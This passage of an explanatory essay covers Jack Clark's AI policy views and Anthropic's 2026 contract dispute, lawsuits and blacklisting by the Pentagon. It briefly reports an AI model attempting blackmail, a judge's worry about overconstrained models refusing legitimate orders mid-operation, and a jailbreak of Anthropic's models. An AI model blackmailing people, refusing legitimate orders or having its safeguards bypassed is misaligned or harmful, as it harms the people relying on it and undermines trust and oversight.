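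Export controls are a more practical source of leverage. Clark objected strongly to a decision to license Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China, which he said would surrender America's most critical advantage in AI. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of H20s in early 2025, and DeepSeek had reportedly delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an essay in the ChinAI newsletter, objected that controls may push China to build its own high-end chips. That risk matters more the longer powerful AI takes to arrive, so the case for controls relies on Clark's expectation that it will arrive soon.

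Despite Clark's request for export restrictions on chips, the administration later moved to approve sales to China of another Nvidia chip, the H200, according to a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing. Clark had also asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights", the files that make up a trained model. In June 2026 the government briefly placed Anthropic's own two most capable models under export controls, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*.

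### The arms-race objection

Critics argue that talk of a race makes the race worse. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas spread among US policymakers after the release of ChatGPT: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board, was imminent; that it would arrive suddenly; and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. Anyone who believes all three will think little matters more than beating China. Clark told Congress that the technology was about 18 months away and that America needed an "enduring advantage" in it.

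The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, complained that most of the hearing was based on the assumption that what matters is whether democracy "wins". Mahnken had called China a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions. Mowshowitz pointed out that if America answers each Chinese advance by going faster, China will follow at the faster pace. He also thought that in a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), everyone loses by default, even if America gets there first. He appreciated Clark's warnings about safety but thought Clark was holding back about how serious the danger was.

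In October, Clark (2025) used his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, to summarize research by the think tank RAND on preventive attacks, in which a country strikes to stop a rival from gaining the upper hand. RAND found such attacks most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. "Uh oh!" Clark wrote. He saw a dilemma for people who work on AI policy, because explaining powerful AI to leaders could make war more likely, while saying little would leave them unprepared.

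Clark had spent the June hearing explaining it to them, and his procurement plan adds to the problem. As he summarized RAND's reasoning, the risk of attack falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the military, because rivals then feel they have time to catch up. In March, in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), he had forecast economic growth of only 3 to 5 percent from AI, but rapid adoption where it matters for national security. By his account, military and intelligence agencies are among the places where AI will spread fastest, and he was asking Congress to speed that up. Adopting AI too slowly also carries risks, which may be greater, but Clark did not weigh them against the risk of attack in his testimony or in the newsletter, where he passed on RAND's suggestion to make data centers harder to destroy.

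Clark had a partial answer to the charge of racing. Export controls are meant to widen America's lead by slowing China, so that America does not have to rely on speed alone. He also told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that a country that neglects safety will lose, because nobody wants an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally attempts blackmail.

Clark gave his fullest answer in a 2026 essay for Anthropic, written with Favaro. They wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible, but that if only the more cautious developers slowed down, "the least cautious actors" could catch up and leave everyone less safe. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They admitted that verification would be hard, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The Council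 on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

This is a good reason for one company or country not to unilaterally stop building AI. It is a weaker reason to adopt AI for military work as fast as possible, because a government can keep developing frontier models while moving slowly on the riskiest uses. Clark could reply that rivals will not move slowly on those uses. If so, verification matters as much for military use as for training, and neither his 2025 testimony nor the 2026 essay includes a plan for checking how armies use AI.

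## The Pentagon contract and its breakdown, July 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025, Clark told Congress that agencies should buy directly from AI labs. The Pentagon signed such a contract with Anthropic the next month. It was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic called it "a new chapter" in its support for national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). Eight months later, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon after they disagreed over two uses of Claude that Anthropic would not allow. Clark now had to speak for a company that wanted the military to adopt AI but had refused the Pentagon's terms.

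### From contract to blacklist

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk how he thought the dispute began. In fall 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, looked at the department's frontier AI contracts and decided their limits on use were too onerous. Ball said earlier officials under both Biden and Trump had accepted those limits. He thought Anthropic gave up some of them when Michael reopened the terms, but it would not give up the two that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

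In January 2026 a Pentagon memo required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Officials then spent a month leaking their anger at Anthropic to reporters, according to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and reportedly told him to supply a Claude model for any lawful purpose or face the consequences. The threats were to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, and to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar its product from defense contracts.

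Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called the two threats contradictory, because one was based on Anthropic being a security risk and the other on Claude being essential to security. They are less contradictory than he suggested. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reported that defense leaders had realized how indispensable Anthropic was and saw the risk of losing access to it. A department can reasonably worry about a supplier because it depends on that supplier, although the usual remedy is to find a second one.

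The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). The order gave agencies six months to wind down. In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, Mowshowitz called canceling the contract this way perfectly reasonable, but thought the designation turned a setback into a disaster. Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei promised to sue, and to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition so that troops would not lose it "in the middle of major combat operations".

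### Why Anthropic refused these two uses

Amodei rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, though he conceded that some of it may be legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and each record reveals little on its own. An analyst might spend a day combining such records to learn about one suspect's life, but a powerful model could do the same for everyone in a city. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with this ability, so a promise to stay within the law did not satisfy him.

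Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on practical grounds, saying that current frontier models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to democracies, and said fully autonomous ones might become critical too. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Clark had used similar reasoning in September 2025, when he called human oversight of Claude Gov important given the technology's stage at the time.

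The weapons restriction should therefore end if models become reliable enough, although Amodei did not say how reliable they would need to be. Better models would strengthen the case for the surveillance restriction. That restriction is narrower than the principle behind it, because it protects people inside the United States but not people in France or Japan, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. This limit fits poorly with Clark's claim to Congress that AI from democracies would be better for all of humanity.

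### The courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

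On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and had not retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. That danger is real if Anthropic trains a model to refuse certain tasks, since the model could mistake a legitimate order for a forbidden one. The danger is much smaller if the limit exists only in a contract, because a contract term doesn't make the model stop working during an operation. Amodei had described the two restrictions as both contract terms and safeguards, so the court had some reason to worry.

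Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, but three cases are few to base a prediction on.

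The Pentagon's designation therefore still stands, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government. Contractors now have a reason to avoid Claude. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

### Clark's factory

By the time of the lawsuits, Clark had become Anthropic's head of public benefit and was starting the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. In March the journalist Derek Thompson asked him why private companies should build AI at all, pointing out that Anthropic often compares AI to nuclear weapons, which American law does not let private firms build (Thompson 2026, *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*).

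Clark answered that AI is "like a factory that produces cars, micro scooters, animals, and nuclear weapons". Earlier technologies came from particular industries and had particular purposes. Because AI can become almost anything, he thought society had to decide how to govern the factory and what to do with each thing it makes. He would not discuss the talks with the Pentagon, but said Anthropic had committed to national security work early because AI was going to affect every part of life.

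Thompson again asked Clark to defend private control, and Clark described Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. He said Anthropic and the agency had spent years testing how well AI understood nuclear technology. Anthropic used the results to build evaluations so that it would not release a model that understood nuclear weapons. Clark said some things "absolutely should only be the domain of government", and that a company's job was to find the areas where its technology was inappropriate and work with government to remove the technology's abilities in those areas.

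This is a good model for keeping dangerous knowledge from the public, but it does not fit the Pentagon dispute well. In the nuclear work, the company and the government both wanted to deny that knowledge to terrorists and other outsiders. In February 2026 Anthropic was denying something to the government itself. Officials could even use Clark's principle to argue that if some weapons belong only to government, government should also decide when an autonomous weapon is ready.

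The nuclear work is more useful as an example of how to settle such a disagreement. Experts from the agency and the company tested the models together, and Anthropic acted on what they found. The Pentagon and Anthropic could do the same for weapons by agreeing in advance on an acceptable error rate for identifying targets and on who measures it. Testing could not settle the surveillance question, because a model that tracks citizens more accurately does more harm.

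### "A narrow contracting dispute"

On April 13, Clark spoke at the Semafor World Economy summit in Washington. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public, largely because of its hacking abilities. *Anthropic co-founder confirms the company briefed the Trump administration on Mythos* reports his explanation for briefing a government that Anthropic was also suing. According to Claw Times, citing Reuters, he called the fight with the Pentagon "a narrow contracting dispute" that should not get in the way of the company's concern for national security. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," he said, and he promised briefings on the next models too.

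"Narrow" describes what Anthropic had refused, since it objected to two uses and accepted the rest, but it doesn't describe the dispute that followed. The president had tried to remove the company from every federal agency, and Anthropic was arguing in court that its designation as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) noted. Clark had a reason to play down the fight, because he wanted officials to keep listening.

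In 2019, Clark advised AI researchers to talk to militaries about safety. The Mythos briefings followed that advice more closely than his 2025 testimony did, because in April he was again offering information to security officials, this time without also selling them anything. The briefings also suggest that an AI company can be heard without supplying the military, since the administration accepted them from a company it had blacklisted. But it might not have met with a company that lacked a model like Mythos.

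### The June interviews

The June export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, had a different cause. Masnick (2026) reported that Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). A few days later Clark discussed the problem on the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots, in the episode *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*.

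Clark said that jet engines built for airliners and for missiles can be treated differently. In AI, the properties that matter to national security are intertwined with the ones that make money. He wanted independent testing for dangerous abilities, and suggested checking customers' identities so that a drug company could use a powerful biology model without everyone else getting access. These ideas are sensible for private customers, but they would not have helped with the Pentagon, because Anthropic knew who that customer was and objected to what it might do.

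When a host complained that some models refuse to write a student's essay, Clark said he thought of language models as "more akin to institutions than tools", according to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript. He said institutions have rules, some of which exist for safety. He was not talking about the military, but the idea is relevant to the contract. Buyers expect to decide how to use a tool, but they expect a hospital or law firm to follow professional rules that clients cannot waive. The comparison only partly supports Anthropic's position, because governments and professional bodies write many of those rules, while Anthropic writes most of Claude's. Clark called choosing a model's rules a puzzle for society.

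He also told Odd Lots that China might be 6 to 12 months behind in AI, and that he leaned toward 12. He used this to explain why Anthropic would not stop developing frontier AI, since losing the competition could mean losing a huge share of the future global economy. A one-year lead would also give the Pentagon some time to test a weapon before removing the person who controls it.

Clark spoke more directly about military uses in Reason's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), an interview published on June 24. He told the host, Nick Gillespie, an old joke that armies are logistics companies with "a sharp bit at the very end". In his account, most of what AI could do for militaries was the same office work it did for everyone else. But he also expected new capabilities at the frontier, which he compared to earlier inventions such as hypersonic missiles, nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. He said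 militaries, governments and citizens would have to debate the new capabilities.

The joke makes military AI sound duller than it was. In February Amodei had listed the Pentagon's uses of Claude as intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Operational planning is much closer to combat than processing invoices is. Clark was more candid in his historical comparisons, though debate about those weapons has had very uneven results. Most countries have banned biological weapons, which he also mentioned, but the United States never joined the treaty against cluster munitions.

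### Should a supplier limit an elected government?

According to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, the Pentagon holds that the state, not a company's values or usage policy, should decide which lawful military uses to allow. The firm that builds a fighter jet does not choose its missions, and voters cannot remove Dario Amodei. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar view when OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. According to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* (2026), Altman thought an elected government should define ethical use, and OpenAI let the Pentagon decide what counted as lawful surveillance and autonomous weapons.

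Amodei made his own aircraft comparison, likening Anthropic to a manufacturer that tells customers what its plane can safely do, according to a study guide to his interview *Anthropic's CEO explains why he took on the Pentagon*. The comparison works for weapons, where the objection is about reliability, but not for surveillance, which Amodei opposed even if Claude did it flawlessly. Anthropic did substitute its judgment for the law's on surveillance, and it needs a different defense for that.

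The better defense of Anthropic is that no company has to sell to the government. The government had accepted Anthropic's terms in 2025, and when it wanted different ones it could have gone to another supplier, as Amodei acknowledged. AEI called the Pentagon's claim of authority reasonable but said the department could not retaliate against a company for refusing a new deal. Reason's *Anthropic win reaffirms private sector's right to put conditions on government dealings* (2026) interpreted Lin's ruling the same way. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who has long covered AI risk, said supporters of regulation had always cared about how the government gets involved and on what terms, and never meant that any involvement was good.

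This answers the charge that Anthropic had usurped the government's role, but the answer depends on companies being able to refuse. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. Thompson put the company's annual recurring revenue in March at more than $20 billion, so the contract made up at most about half of one percent of revenue. The designation cost Anthropic far more, billions in lost business by its own account. A smaller company threatened with such a designation would probably sign.

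### What the restrictions leave open

Other critics think Anthropic restricted too little. Axios reported that the military used Claude in the operations in Venezuela and Iran. After the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Scientific American reported that the question alarmed the Pentagon, though Anthropic denied that the question was meant as disapproval. It is not publicly clear how the military used Claude in either operation. The two restrictions would not have ruled out either operation, because both were foreign and people could still decide whether to attack.

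Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons applies only when no person decides. Suppose a model lists 600 targets and an officer has ten hours to approve them. The officer would have one minute for each, enough to notice an obvious mistake but not to check the intelligence behind the target. The ban would permit this because a human is still in the loop. The reliability problem Amodei described would remain, since an officer in a hurry will tend to trust the list.

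Anthropic could close this gap by requiring a minimum standard of review, such as a second source for every target. But that would involve the company in how the military fights, and Amodei has said that operational decisions are not the role of any private company. He described the two restrictions as limits on broad areas of use, which makes them easier to defend in a dispute with the Pentagon but less useful to civilians. Any change that satisfied one group of critics would strengthen the other group's case.

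Anthropic's restrictions also bind only Anthropic. In September Clark told NPR that slowing AI was a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). Military limits have the same problem, since the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, praised Anthropic's refusal but said that basic rights must not depend on "a company's internal policy". In *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), he asked lawmakers to write the restrictions into law. A law would bind every supplier and leave the decision with people whom voters can remove. It would also let Congress set the standard of human review that Anthropic is reluctant to impose on an army.
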